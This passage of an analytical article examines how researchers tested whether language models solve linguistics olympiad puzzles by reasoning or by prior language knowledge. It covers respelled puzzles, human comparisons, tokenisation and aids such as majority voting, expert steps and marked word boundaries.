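
Obfuscation is a better test in principle, because the puzzle remains solvable. Khouja and colleagues remapped the letters of the puzzle language consistently across the examples, questions and answers. A model can then no longer recognise the words, but solving the puzzle from the examples should take the same steps as before.

They first removed clues outside the words themselves. For instance, they replaced "Ulwa" with "Language X" and deleted the statement that people speak it in Nicaragua. For each of the 82 problems, someone who knew linguistics olympiads then listed the units of spelling, counting letter combinations such as the English *sh* as one unit because they stand for one sound. They then decided which units a program could exchange without damaging the solution, and the program chose a mapping at random within those limits.

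The limits matter most when a rule depends on how sounds resemble each other. In the Turkish problem, each of the vowel pairs *e/i*, *o/u*, *ö/ü* and *a/ı* has its own form of the suffix *-siz*, "without", so a mapping may replace one whole pair with another but must not split a pair. Of the 40,320 ways to arrange the eight vowels, only 24 keep each pair together and preserve the order within it, including the one that changes nothing.

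The table below shows six Turkish words under two mappings. Both leave the consonants unchanged so that the vowel changes are easier to see. The careful mapping turns *e/i* into *o/u*, *o/u* into *a/ı*, *a/ı* into *ö/ü*, and *ö/ü* into *e/i*. The careless mapping only swaps *i* and *u*.

| Meaning | Turkish | Careful mapping | Careless mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a house | evsiz | ovsuz | evsuz |
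| without a trace | izsiz | uzsuz | uzsuz |
| without a road | yolsuz | yalsız | yolsiz |
| without salt | tuzsuz | tızsız | tizsiz |
| without milk | sütsüz | sitsiz | sütsüz |
| without money | parasız | pörösüz | parasız |

The careful mapping keeps *-suz* after *o* or *u* and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The careless one puts *-suz* after *e* or *u* and *-siz* after *o* or *i*.

Suppose the examples include "without a trace" and "without salt", and a question asks for "without a house". In Turkish, the solver sees *-siz* after *i* and *-suz* after *u*. Because *e* resembles *i* more than *u*, the solver correctly answers *evsiz*. After the careless mapping, the same reasoning still gives *evsiz*, but the official answer is now *evsuz*. Nobody can find that answer by reasoning unless the examples include a word with *e*. If the examples include all eight vowels, the solver can still list which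 suffix goes with each vowel, but has no natural rule to follow.

Other problems need different limits. In one on Somali, the verb ending *-tay* becomes *-day* after *q*, *c*, *x* or an apostrophe, which stand for sounds made far back in the mouth. A respelling may swap these four symbols with one another but not with other consonants, and it must leave *t* and *d* unchanged. Even with these and a few other restrictions, the problem has more than four million possible respellings.

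Some words must keep their spelling because it can give solvers a clue. In a puzzle on Taa, many contestants got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* was a borrowed word for "box". A Swedish puzzle asks which adjective is related to an English one with the same meaning, and the answer depends on noticing that *lill-* resembles "little". Khouja and colleagues kept such words wherever they might help a solver, and also kept the names of people, gods and sacred places.

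Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that they could be solved with the same reasoning as the originals. One found the new versions slightly harder because the languages looked less familiar, while the other thought they were equally difficult. Both found the respelling disorienting because they already knew the original problems.

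Respelling a language disguises its words but not its grammar. In respelled Turkish, verbs still come last and suffixes match the vowels before them, so a model that has learned these patterns from Turkish or Hungarian can use them. Respelling mainly removes the advantage of knowing the vocabulary and the exact form of the endings, so Khouja and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it makes solving a problem from prior knowledge impossible.

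### The scores on respelled puzzles

Khouja and colleagues tested 15 model variants on LingOly-TOO, using the original problems and up to six respellings of each. The best models got about 59% on the originals. The top score on the respelled versions was 48%, by GPT-5, which got 81% on the easiest level of these problems and about 31% on the hardest.

More reasoning before the answer helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the respelled problems with extended reasoning and 30% without it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at its high reasoning setting and 13% at its low one, though at the low setting it gave no answer to about a sixth of the questions.

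These models date from 2025 or earlier. Garnham and Shareghi, who used one respelling of each problem, also tested models of that generation. DeepSeek R1 scored 29.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.4% with an ordinary prompt. The models that reached medal level in 2026 are newer, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

GPT-5's score fell further, to 29%, when Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst version of each question. They concluded that its reasoning was brittle. But any solver that gets some versions of a question right and others wrong will score lower on the worst version than on average. If a solver had a 48% chance of answering each version correctly, regardless of the others, it would get all six versions of a question right about 1% of the time (0.48⁶), and that would be its worst-version score. A solver that always succeeded on the same 48% of questions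 would still score 48%.

GPT-5 was between these extremes and much nearer to the second. It apparently solved nearly 30% of the material in every spelling, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing or relying on familiar words. This is evidence of inconsistency, as Khouja and colleagues say, but it is also some of the best evidence in their study that the model could work out rules from the examples. They also found signs of this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning. In two problems that it solved in every spelling, the model identified prefixes and suffixes and worked out their meaning each time. In many others, it repeated the same analysis, sometimes reaching different conclusions.

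The size of the drop depended on the language. Averaged over models and respellings, scores fell by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem and on a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. Majmudar and Filatova had found that o1 solved puzzles in all three languages perfectly, and suspected that it was translating from what it already knew of the languages. On problems in Tadaksahak and Navajo, some respellings raised the scores. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text in a language a model had seen. At the two hardest levels, scores fell significantly more on problems in languages with more speakers, for both reasoning models and other models.

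This pattern is the strongest evidence that prior knowledge of the languages had raised the original scores. If respelling hurt only because the words looked strange, we would expect it to lower scores about as much in Navajo as in Japanese. Khouja and colleagues suggest that a model guesses when it cannot solve a hard problem, and that it guesses better in a language that was common in its training data.

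To separate language knowledge from memorisation, they also used five UK problems from 2025 before these appeared online:

| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% |

All four models scored lower, although none could have memorised the answers, and the average fell from 19% to 13%. Memorisation therefore cannot fully explain the drop on the older problems. The size of this six-point drop is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only five problems.

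### People lose points too

A drop in a model's score after respelling is evidence of a shortcut only if respelling does not make the puzzle harder for a solver who never knew the language. Khouja and colleagues tested this with 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person got one of six easy problems, in either its original or a respelled version, chosen at random. The researchers also changed some words so that nobody could find the answers online. In the Kabyle problem, for example, they replaced the verb "to run" with "to steal", which follows the same pattern.

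People averaged 21.7% on the original puzzles and 16.0% on the respelled versions, a loss of 5.7 points. The evidence for this loss is borderline, with a p-value of 0.041 by one test and 0.059 by another. Judging by the standard error in the second analysis, the true loss could be anywhere from about zero to 12 points. Random answers would have averaged 9%, and only half the participants did better than that.

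Khouja and colleagues are unsure why people who did not know the language did worse on respelled problems. The odd letter combinations may have discouraged them, since those with respelled problems tended to give up sooner. Knowing English also helps a little with some of the original problems. The Ligurian one contains *pásta*, and the one on Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, gives the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban".

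Language models lost more than people on the same six problems, but the paper gives their average loss as 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix. The reasoning models lost about as much as people did, roughly 5.8 points. For those models on those problems, the drop is not evidence of a shortcut, since people with no knowledge of the language lost a similar amount. Khouja and colleagues accept that the drop should not be attributed to language knowledge alone.

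Still, similar averages need not have the same cause. The table gives the results for each problem in percent, with the models' scores taken from the appendix and averaged over all models there:

| Problem | People, original | People, respelled | Change | Models, original | Models, respelled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabyle | 27.7 | 12.0 | −15.7 | 24.0 | 19.6 | −4.4 |
| Amele | 15.0 | 3.3 | −11.7 | 7.5 | 3.0 | −4.5 |
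| Tariana | 7.1 | 0.0 | −7.1 | 14.1 | 4.1 | −10.0 |
| Umbrian | 18.7 | 11.5 | −7.1 | 30.0 | 18.7 | −11.3 |
| Ligurian | 22.9 | 24.8 | +1.9 | 44.8 | 16.9 | −27.8 |
| Warlpiri | 39.9 | 44.6 | +4.8 | 46.7 | 27.7 | −19.0 |

The order of the problems by points lost is almost exactly reversed between people and models. If unfamiliar spelling had hurt both in the same way, we would expect it to hurt them on the same problems. The models' large loss on Ligurian, a relative of Italian, fits the idea that they had been using their knowledge of Italian. Their loss on Warlpiri, an Australian language with few speakers, fits it less well. Only about 14 people tried each version of a problem, so the human results for single problems are very rough. The models also had the most points to lose on Ligurian and Warlpiri.

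### Unfamiliar chunks of text

Respelling could also make the puzzles harder for models in a way that doesn't affect people. Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into chunks of one or more characters. Common words and endings get their own chunks, while rare strings of letters are split into smaller pieces. After respelling, the tokeniser may split the same suffix differently in different words, which makes it harder for the model to identify the shared suffix.

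Khouja and colleagues looked into this with Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. They tried putting dashes between the letters of the puzzle language, and also making every letter a separate chunk. The scores are exact match, in percent:

| | Normal chunks | Dashes between letters | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 8.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Respelled puzzles | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

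Neither change helped, and Khouja and colleagues concluded that the tokeniser alone does not explain the drop. But the experiment does not settle the question, because Aya had learned to read normal chunks, and separating the letters created a new difficulty even if it removed the original one. The gap between original and respelled puzzles also shrank, from 3.7 points with normal chunks to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with single letters. Much of the advantage of the original spelling may therefore have depended on familiar chunks. Or perhaps Aya could no longer recognise words it knew once they were split, in which case the advantage came from knowing the language. Aya also got fewer than one answer in ten right, so its results are a poor guide to how GPT-5 reads.

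An earlier experiment by Sánchez and colleagues also suggests that unfamiliar writing itself lowers scores. They took 16 *Linguini* problems on which Claude 3 Opus had scored at least 75% and rewrote the puzzle languages in other alphabets. The model's average score fell from 85.7% to 65.3% in Greek letters, 63.3% in Georgian, 56.1% in Cyrillic and 38.8% in Armenian. On 13 of the problems, however, it did at least as well in one of the new alphabets as in the Latin one, which Sánchez and colleagues took as a sign that it relied on the examples rather than on earlier knowledge.

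However, the best of four attempts is a generous standard. Choosing problems with high scores has the opposite effect, because those scores would tend to fall on any second attempt. A new alphabet also doesn't hide the language well, since a model that knows Turkish and the Cyrillic alphabet could recognise Turkish words in Cyrillic letters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about language knowledge, but it is one more reason not to attribute the whole drop in LingOly-TOO scores to removed knowledge.

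### Removing names and background in 2026

In the IOL-AI Challenge, by contrast, models' knowledge of the five languages correlated only weakly with their automatic scores on the problems. Sánchez and colleagues tested this knowledge by giving nine large models multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.27 for the 33 questions about the languages, such as whether Iquito has tones, 0.34 for the 40 that asked the model to pick out a real word, and 0.38 for both sets together.

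They concluded that knowledge of the languages does not determine the models' success. With nine models, though, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and one of 0.38 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one. The word questions are also a rough measure, because some of the wrong options look unpronounceable. For example, one Yup'ik question offers *at'aiqnt*, *aknaepvn*, *oykey* and the real word *nanevpak*.

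In a second test, the researchers removed the languages' names and all background about them, such as the language family and where people speak the language. They ran seven models three times on each version. The scores below combine chrF and exact match, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the change:

| Model | With name and background | Without | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
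| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1 | 57.2 | −3.0 | −15.2 to +10.0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 50.2 | −5.6 | −16.2 to +3.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.2 | 39.5 | −0.7 | −16.9 to +12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.4 | 46.8 | +7.4 | −11.0 to +28.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 38.0 | 26.3 | −11.7 | −23.3 to +0.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 25.4 | 26.7 | +1.2 | −19.8 to +18.2 |
| Command A+ | 14.0 | 8.0 | −5.9 | −18.0 to +3.3 |

Five models did worse and two did better, for an average loss of 2.6 points. None of the changes is statistically significant.

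When the researchers averaged over the models for each language, only Yélî Dnye had a significant drop, from 21.0 to 15.2, with six of the seven models doing worse. But the language's name is a clue to this puzzle. One item is *nkéli dnye*, "English language", and a solver who knows that the puzzle's language is called Yélî Dnye can guess that *dnye* means "language". A student could use the same clue, so the drop does not show that the models had been relying on outside knowledge.

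Some models show their reasoning, and it often drew on such knowledge by mentioning the puzzle language's family or region. On the Sakurabiat problem, it referred to how languages in the Tupian family, which includes Sakurabiat, name kin. On the Yélî Dnye problem, it referred to patterns from Papuan and Oceanic languages, although the problem describes Yélî Dnye as having no known relatives. Sánchez and colleagues found no consistent sign that these ideas raised the scores.

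### How both findings can hold

Khouja and colleagues found that models benefit from language knowledge, while Sánchez and colleagues found little sign of it. Both can be right, because they tested very different languages. The UK problems include Japanese, Italian and Finnish, in which models have read enormous amounts of text. The five languages of the 2026 international contest are all very rare in training data. Khouja and colleagues also found that knowledge matters less in languages with few speakers, so from these results we would expect a small effect in Komnzo or Sakurabiat.

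The researchers also removed different things. Respelling hides every word of the puzzle language, while deleting the name leaves the words unchanged, so a model that knows some Yup'ik can still recognise *nanevpak* when the problem calls the language "Language X". Deleting the name shows whether the label and the background help, but a model could score just as well without them and still be relying heavily on words it already knew.

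Newer models may depend less on language knowledge. Khouja and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and in their human trial the reasoning models' scores fell less than the others'. If the models of 2026 are better at working from the examples, they may guess less. This is plausible, but no experiment here gave old and new models the same puzzles altered in the same way.

Finally, the 2026 tests were too small to rule out a substantial effect. Khouja and colleagues used 82 problems with up to six respellings each, while Sánchez and colleagues used five problems and three runs. All seven confidence intervals in the table above include an 11-point loss, the size of the drop for the best models in LingOly-TOO. The lack of an average effect is therefore weak evidence that knowledge does not matter, even for these rare languages.

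The rarity of the languages is still the main safeguard against prior knowledge of them inflating the gold-medal score. A stronger test would respell the five 2026 problems as carefully as the Turkish one and give both versions to Claude Opus 4.8 several times. If the model still solved the Komnzo verbs in letters that no Komnzo text has ever used, knowledge of Komnzo words could not explain its success. A large drop in its score would be harder to interpret, because the strange spelling alone could cause some of it. People would have to solve both versions too, to show how much.

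## Helping the solver without giving the answer

Researchers have respelled puzzles and removed their examples, which takes help away from the solver. They have also given models extra attempts, clearer text or a better procedure. If a model then scores higher on the same puzzles, a lack of reasoning does not fully explain its first score, because the model had some ability that it had failed to show.

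That conclusion doesn't follow if the help did part of the reasoning. A student who is told by a teacher that *-ã* marks the object will write better Chickasaw, but the improvement is weak evidence of what the student could have worked out alone. So it matters what each aid supplies. A program that tidies the layout of the answers adds nothing about the language, but a linguist who splits the words into stems and endings has already done some of the analysis.

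### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Tired speakers make grammatical mistakes in their own language without having forgotten its grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because some superficial constraint hides the ability. Firestone asked for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines face similar constraints.

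In *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested the same ability in more and less demanding ways. For example, a researcher can test whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one by asking it in words, which is more demanding, or by comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for small models. A low score is therefore a poorer guide to the ability of a small model than to that of a large one.

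Linguistic puzzles require the solver to copy unfamiliar letters correctly, answer every item in order and keep to a layout. Reducing these demands doesn't always make a test more accurate. A matching puzzle, for example, requires less spelling but makes lucky guesses more likely.

### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

Researchers have argued about the same problem using letter-string analogies, a simpler kind of puzzle. The solver sees that *a b c d* changes to *a b c e* and has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 these and several other kinds of analogy, and the model matched or outperformed college students on most of them.

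The ordinary alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore gave people and models a new alphabet, with some letters out of place or with symbols instead of letters. If *m* and *n* trade places, the answer to the problem above becomes *i j k n*. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogical reasoning was less general than people's.

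In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also require the solver to count through an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run short programs to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did. Such a program can find a letter's place in the list, but the model still has to draw the analogy and work out that the last letter should move one place.

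One good objection is that Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, so they were not simply unable to read the list. Another is that people solved the problems without a computer. A solver that can reliably apply "the next letter" only in a familiar alphabet, or only with a program to look it up, has a narrower grasp of the idea than a person does.

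The two experiments are consistent with each other. GPT-4 could find the rule but could not reliably apply it in an unfamiliar alphabet. Whether that was a failure of analogical reasoning depends on whether the term covers applying a rule as well as finding it. Respelled linguistic puzzles raise the same question, since a model may find the right suffix and then misspell a word made of letter combinations that are new to it.

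### Thirty-two attempts

Garnham and Shareghi have made the most thorough attempt to help models with linguistic puzzles. They took one respelled version of LingOly-TOO's 82 problems and had three models attempt all 1,005 questions 32 times, with some randomness in the models' word choice. In 46 of the problems, they also shuffled the examples between attempts, because the order can affect a language model's answers even when it makes no difference to the solution.

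The simplest aid was a majority vote, in which the answer that a model gave most often became its final answer. They also tried a judge, meaning that the same model saw all the different answers it had given and picked the best. Finally, they combined voting with prompts that set out a procedure for solving each type of puzzle. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got exactly right:

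| | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 29.9 | 23.4 | 12.8 |
| Judge picks from 32 answers | 32.2 | 29.2 | 13.9 |
| Majority vote of 32 | 35.5 | 31.2 | 16.6 |
| Set procedure and majority vote | 34.8 | 36.5 | 17.7 |
| Right answer among the 32 | 58.3 | 54.6 | 38.0 |

The full method raised the scores by 4.9, 13.1 and 4.9 points. For DeepSeek R1, voting alone worked slightly better.

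Voting adds no information about the language, and it doesn't help a solver that guesses evenly. If a model picks at random from four equally likely answers, the most common of its 32 answers will be right about one time in four, the same as a single guess. Voting helps only where the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. If a model is right in 30% of its attempts, the vote will usually pick the right answer when its mistakes are all different, but a wrong one when it makes the same mistake 40% of the time. Voting raised scores by between 3.8 and 7.8 points, which is good evidence that on some questions the models gave the right answer more often than any other, even though a single attempt often missed it.

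Voting can't correct a mistake that a solver makes in every attempt, such as always adding *-at* to the first noun in a Chickasaw sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the model most likely to give the same wrong answer in all 32 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to give the same right answer in all 32.

The scores in the last row of the table look more impressive partly because of luck, and nobody can obtain them without the answer key. For each model, the number of questions it answered correctly at least once was roughly twice the number it got right in most attempts. Garnham and Shareghi take this as a sign that most of the questions are not impossible for the models, which mainly lack consistency. But 266 of the 1,005 questions have answers that come from a limited set of options, and a solver who guesses evenly among ten options will be right at least once in 32 attempts about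 97% of the time.

Even if DeepSeek R1 got all 266 of those questions right by luck, it must still have found the answer to at least 43% of the others. Some of those answers may also be luck, because a solver with a one in four chance of guessing "The man loves the woman" correctly in Chickasaw is almost certain to do so at least once in 32 attempts. The row shows how often the model gave a right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the rules.

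For all three models, the judge did worse than the vote. Garnham and Shareghi looked at the reasoning and found that the judge generally had to solve the puzzle itself and then choose the answer closest to its own, so it was in effect one more attempt. In many mathematical problems it is easier to check an answer than to find one, but here the judge saw only the proposed translations, without the rules behind them, which it could have tested on the examples.

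### Writing down the rules first

For Rosetta Stone puzzles, the full method has two steps. The model first writes down everything it can find out about the language, without answering any questions. The prompt includes instructions to look for word meanings, word order, verb forms and the meanings of prefixes and suffixes, and to test every finding on every example. In the same conversation, the model then answers the questions one by one from what it has written.

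Garnham and Shareghi designed this procedure because the models had taken shortcuts. Some had answered after reading only part of the data, and some had changed their interpretation of the grammar from one question to the next. On the Rosetta Stone puzzles alone, the procedure and the vote together raised DeepSeek R1's score by 7.8 points, Gemini's by 13.8 and Llama's by 2.8.

The prompt supplies a checklist, but no facts about the puzzle's language. Anyone who has practised on old olympiad problems knows to look for these things, so the help seems fair if we want to compare models with trained contestants. It is less fair if we want to know whether a model would examine noun endings without being told to. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, often worked this way unprompted, which would explain why the instructions helped it little on Rosetta Stone puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google built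 for speed, gained the most. Part of its low score apparently came from answering too soon.

With only one attempt, however, the full method scored 29.9% for DeepSeek R1, 23.6% for Gemini and 11.2% for Llama, no better than an ordinary attempt. This is partly because the full method handles matching puzzles differently. The model chooses the most likely pair, then the next most likely given the first, and so on, while a program follows the most common choice at each step. The responses were unreadable 22% of the time for DeepSeek R1, 49% for Gemini and 61% for Llama. On matching puzzles, DeepSeek R1 did worse than with the ordinary prompt, but Llama's score rose from 8.5% to 18.4%.

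Llama improved because choosing one pair at a time made it less likely to list the matches in alphabetical order instead of attempting the puzzle. It had sometimes done this with the ordinary prompt, as o1 had with several UK puzzles. When Garnham and Shareghi inspected individual puzzles, they found that the method helped with the first few pairs, which are usually easy, but not with the later, harder ones.

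Even with this help, the models scored well below the best ones. GPT-5 got 48% on respelled versions of the same 82 problems in a single attempt, 11 points more than Gemini got with 32 attempts and a set procedure. The gap is approximate because the two studies average their scores differently, but it suggests that the weaker models' low scores mostly reflect missing ability rather than the way researchers tested them.

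### Right answers in clusters

A solver who works from rules should get several answers right or wrong together, because one rule usually decides more than one answer. Garnham and Shareghi checked this in the attempts where the models had written down rules first. They took the first question of each problem as a sign of whether an attempt had started well, and calculated how much answering it correctly improved the odds on later questions. They adjusted for differences in difficulty between problems, since right answers would otherwise appear to cluster simply because easy problems have many of them.

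The results for Rosetta Stone puzzles were:

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.60 | 1.39 to 1.86 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.29 | 2.00 to 2.62 | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.34 | 1.07 to 1.67 | 57% |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds ratio is the factor by which a right first answer multiplies those odds. The last column applies that factor to a question the model would otherwise get right half the time.

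Garnham and Shareghi conclude that the answers of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini may follow logically from their reasoning, whereas Llama behaves like an "illogical" reasoner. The conclusion about DeepSeek R1 and Gemini is persuasive. A model has the same knowledge of a language in all 32 attempts, so that knowledge can't explain why one attempt goes well throughout and another goes badly. The attempts differ in the analysis the model happened to reach. They may also differ for less interesting reasons, since a wrong layout or a mistake about one common word can spoil several answers.

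Llama's interval overlaps with DeepSeek R1's, so the two may not differ much. Llama also gave so few right answers that any clustering would be hard to detect. Only Gemini's ratio is clearly higher than Llama's.

On number puzzles, the ratio was 2.70 for DeepSeek R1 and 18.80 for Gemini, while Llama's 1.92 was not statistically significant. These puzzles have only 40 questions in total, and once a solver knows what each number word means, the rest is mostly arithmetic.

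### Words already split into parts

Other researchers have changed the text of the puzzle. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) studied which properties of a language make its puzzles hard for models. They chose 64 Rosetta Stone puzzles from modeLing and LingOly, with 629 questions in 41 languages, after removing 29 puzzles that showed signs of contamination in a no-context test. Two former olympiad contestants solved every puzzle and marked which of 50 grammatical features it involved. Ten models attempted the puzzles with six prompts. The best, GPT-4o, got 48.8% of the answers right on average.

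Models did worse on puzzles with more morphological features. GPT-4o's score had a correlation of −0.64 with the number of these features. Every model solved a puzzle in Engenni, a Nigerian language, that had no morphological features. No model solved more than one question in a puzzle in Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language. In Ayutla Mixe, "see" is *nexp* when the subject is "I" and *yexp* when it is "the baby", and many words have several parts like this *n-* or *y-*.

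Scores were also lower when the examples contained just enough evidence for a feature, and higher when the features also exist in English. A puzzle in Mapudungun, which orders adjectives and nouns as English does, was easy for most models. No model got more than 30% right on a similar puzzle in Mixtepec Zapotec, which has the opposite order. A solver that inferred the order from the examples should do equally well on both, so the models seem to have relied on English word order here.

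To test whether morphology was really the obstacle, Choudhary and colleagues took nine puzzles on which models had done poorly and marked the boundaries between the parts of words, using a space or the sign @. These are the scores of Llama 3 70B with spaces, in percent:

| Puzzle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kutenai | 40 | 100 |
| Karelian | 62 | 77 |
| Guugu Yimithirr | 50 | 70 |
| Bangime (first puzzle) | 40 | 60 |
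| Bangime (second puzzle) | 20 | 40 |
| Ilokano | 0 | 33 |
| Lardil | 17 | 33 |
| Totonac | 17 | 33 |
| Ayutla Mixe | 0 | 0 |

The average rose from 27% to 50%. The weakest models hardly gained at all.

Choudhary and colleagues infer that morphology was the main obstacle. They call for better tokenisers, because the tokens that models now receive rarely match the meaningful parts of words in an unfamiliar language. If this mismatch held the models back, their low scores reflect a problem with how the text is split into tokens.

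But the boundaries also supply part of the solution. The annotators based them on published grammars and on the answers to the puzzles, neither of which the solver has. In the Chickasaw puzzle, they would have had to divide *lhiyohli-li*, "I chase her/him", but leave *lhiyohli*, "chases", undivided. This keeps the solver from mistaking the *-li* at the end of the bare verb for "I". It also makes surface-pattern matching easier, since a solver who swaps the stems of the two nouns in pair 4 no longer has to work out where the stems end.

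So the experiment shows that much of the difficulty lay in finding the parts of words, but not whether the tokeniser or weak induction caused it. Khouja and colleagues tested models with separated letters, which broke up the tokeniser's chunks without revealing the boundaries between word parts, but this did not settle the question either.

### Boundaries found by an algorithm

*DUET*, from November 2026, avoids part of this problem. It describes an algorithm that splits words using only the words in the puzzle, without a grammar or the answers. The algorithm looks for places where the next or previous letter becomes harder to predict, which often happens at the edge of a stem or suffix. It then looks for grids, in which every stem in one group occurs with every prefix and ending in another. The Chickasaw words *ofi'at*, *ofi'ã*, *kowi'at* and *kowi'ã* form a small grid of two stems and two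 endings.

A grid may be a coincidence, so the algorithm keeps it only if it makes the words shorter to describe. One example uses 14 Swahili words, 12 of which are verb forms such as *ninasoma*, "I am reading". Spelling out the 12 forms letter by letter takes about 338 bits. Listing each stem and each surrounding piece once takes 116 bits, and specifying which combination makes each word takes another 43. The grid saves 338 − 116 − 43 = 179 bits, so the algorithm keeps it. It then repeats the search inside the pieces and splits *ninasoma* into *ni-na-som-a*.

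The researchers added up to eight possible splits for each word to the prompts for the corrected *PuzzLing Machines*. For comparison, they also had each model propose its own splits before solving the puzzle. They ran everything again with the puzzle languages respelled, replacing vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants but without the hand-made limits of LingOly-TOO. The scores are exact match, in percent, averaged over five runs:

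| | Ordinary prompt | Model's own splits | Algorithm's splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, original | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, respelled | 47.4 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, original | 53.9 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, respelled | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-oss 120B, original | 51.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-oss 120B, respelled | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.4 |

The algorithm's splits helped in every row, but by less than four points, and Gemma and GPT-oss gained less than one point on the original puzzles. On the respelled puzzles, the gains came mainly when the model had to write the puzzle language, where exact match rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points. This makes sense because a solver can often understand a word without splitting it correctly but needs the right parts to build a new one. The statistical tests are exploratory and don't correct for the many comparisons, so some of the apparent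 gains may be due to chance.

These gains are far smaller than the 22 points that Llama 3 70B gained from boundaries marked by hand. The hand-marked boundaries were correct, whereas the algorithm offers several possibilities, all of which may be wrong. Choudhary and colleagues had also picked puzzles that models did badly on, which left more room for improvement. The models of 2026 may already be better at finding the parts of words. On the respelled puzzles, most of Gemma's improvement came from proposing its own splits first, which gave it no new information.

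However, the algorithm does some of the induction for the model, since finding that two stems share two endings is a step towards the rule. It does not identify what the endings mean, so a model that benefits from it must still connect *-ã* with the object of the English sentence.

### Steps written by an expert

Khouja and colleagues gave more direct help. For two LingOly-TOO problems, team members with olympiad experience wrote steps to guide the solver. They tested four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and o3-mini at its high setting. The average score on the respelled versions rose from 66% to 76%, and all four models improved.

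The gain from these steps is the weakest evidence of hidden ability, because the steps came from people who knew the solution. It shows that the models could use good intermediate steps, which is how Khouja and colleagues read it. They also chose the two problems because their solutions were short, and the models were already doing well on them, so the same gain might not appear on a long problem about verb forms.

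Even with an expert's guidance, the models got about one in four answers wrong, so they had some difficulty besides finding the right steps.

### The same model with better output

In the IOL-AI Challenge, much of the help given to models was unrelated to language. The winning team got a combined score of 19.8 from Qwen 2.5 14B, twice what the organisers' example program got with the same model. The team's program had the model answer once in the ordinary way, then several more times with some randomness while time remained. It replaced the first answer only if several of the later ones agreed on a different one.

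Sánchez and colleagues estimated the effect of individual techniques by comparing each team's runs with and without them:

| Technique | Teams compared | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among several answers | 21 | +2.08 |
| Retrying or reformatting answers | 14 | +1.40 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | 25 | −1.55 |
| Asking for answers in JSON | 10 | −4.66 |

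Comparing runs from the same team keeps a technique from looking good merely because strong teams used it. But a team's later programs probably differed from its earlier ones in other ways, so these figures are rough.

The loss from step-by-step reasoning is surprising, since Garnham and Shareghi had raised scores by making models write down their analysis. In the challenge, the written reasoning made it harder for programs to find the answers in the output, and it used up part of the 30-minute limit. None of the ten leading entries used step-by-step prompts. The lower scores may be due to the time limit and the output format, so they don't show that reasoning is unhelpful for linguistic puzzles.

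Larger models also lost points because of layout. When Sánchez and colleagues cleaned up GLM 5.2's responses, its combined score rose from 30.5 to 45.0, although the model had not solved anything more.

Some ways of improving a model's output also do part of the solving for it. One of the leading teams answered matching puzzles by reading off the probability that the model gave each letter, then assigning the letters so that none appeared twice. The team's program therefore ruled out translations that already belonged to other sentences, which is part of solving a matching puzzle.

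A doubled score also need not mean that the original score captured only half of the model's ability. The jury gave the winning entry only 5.9 points out of 100. Better handling of the output had recovered some correct answers, perhaps including lucky guesses. The jury did not mark the organisers' example program, so there is no way to tell whether the winning entry analysed the five languages any better.

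## Separating rule discovery from rule use

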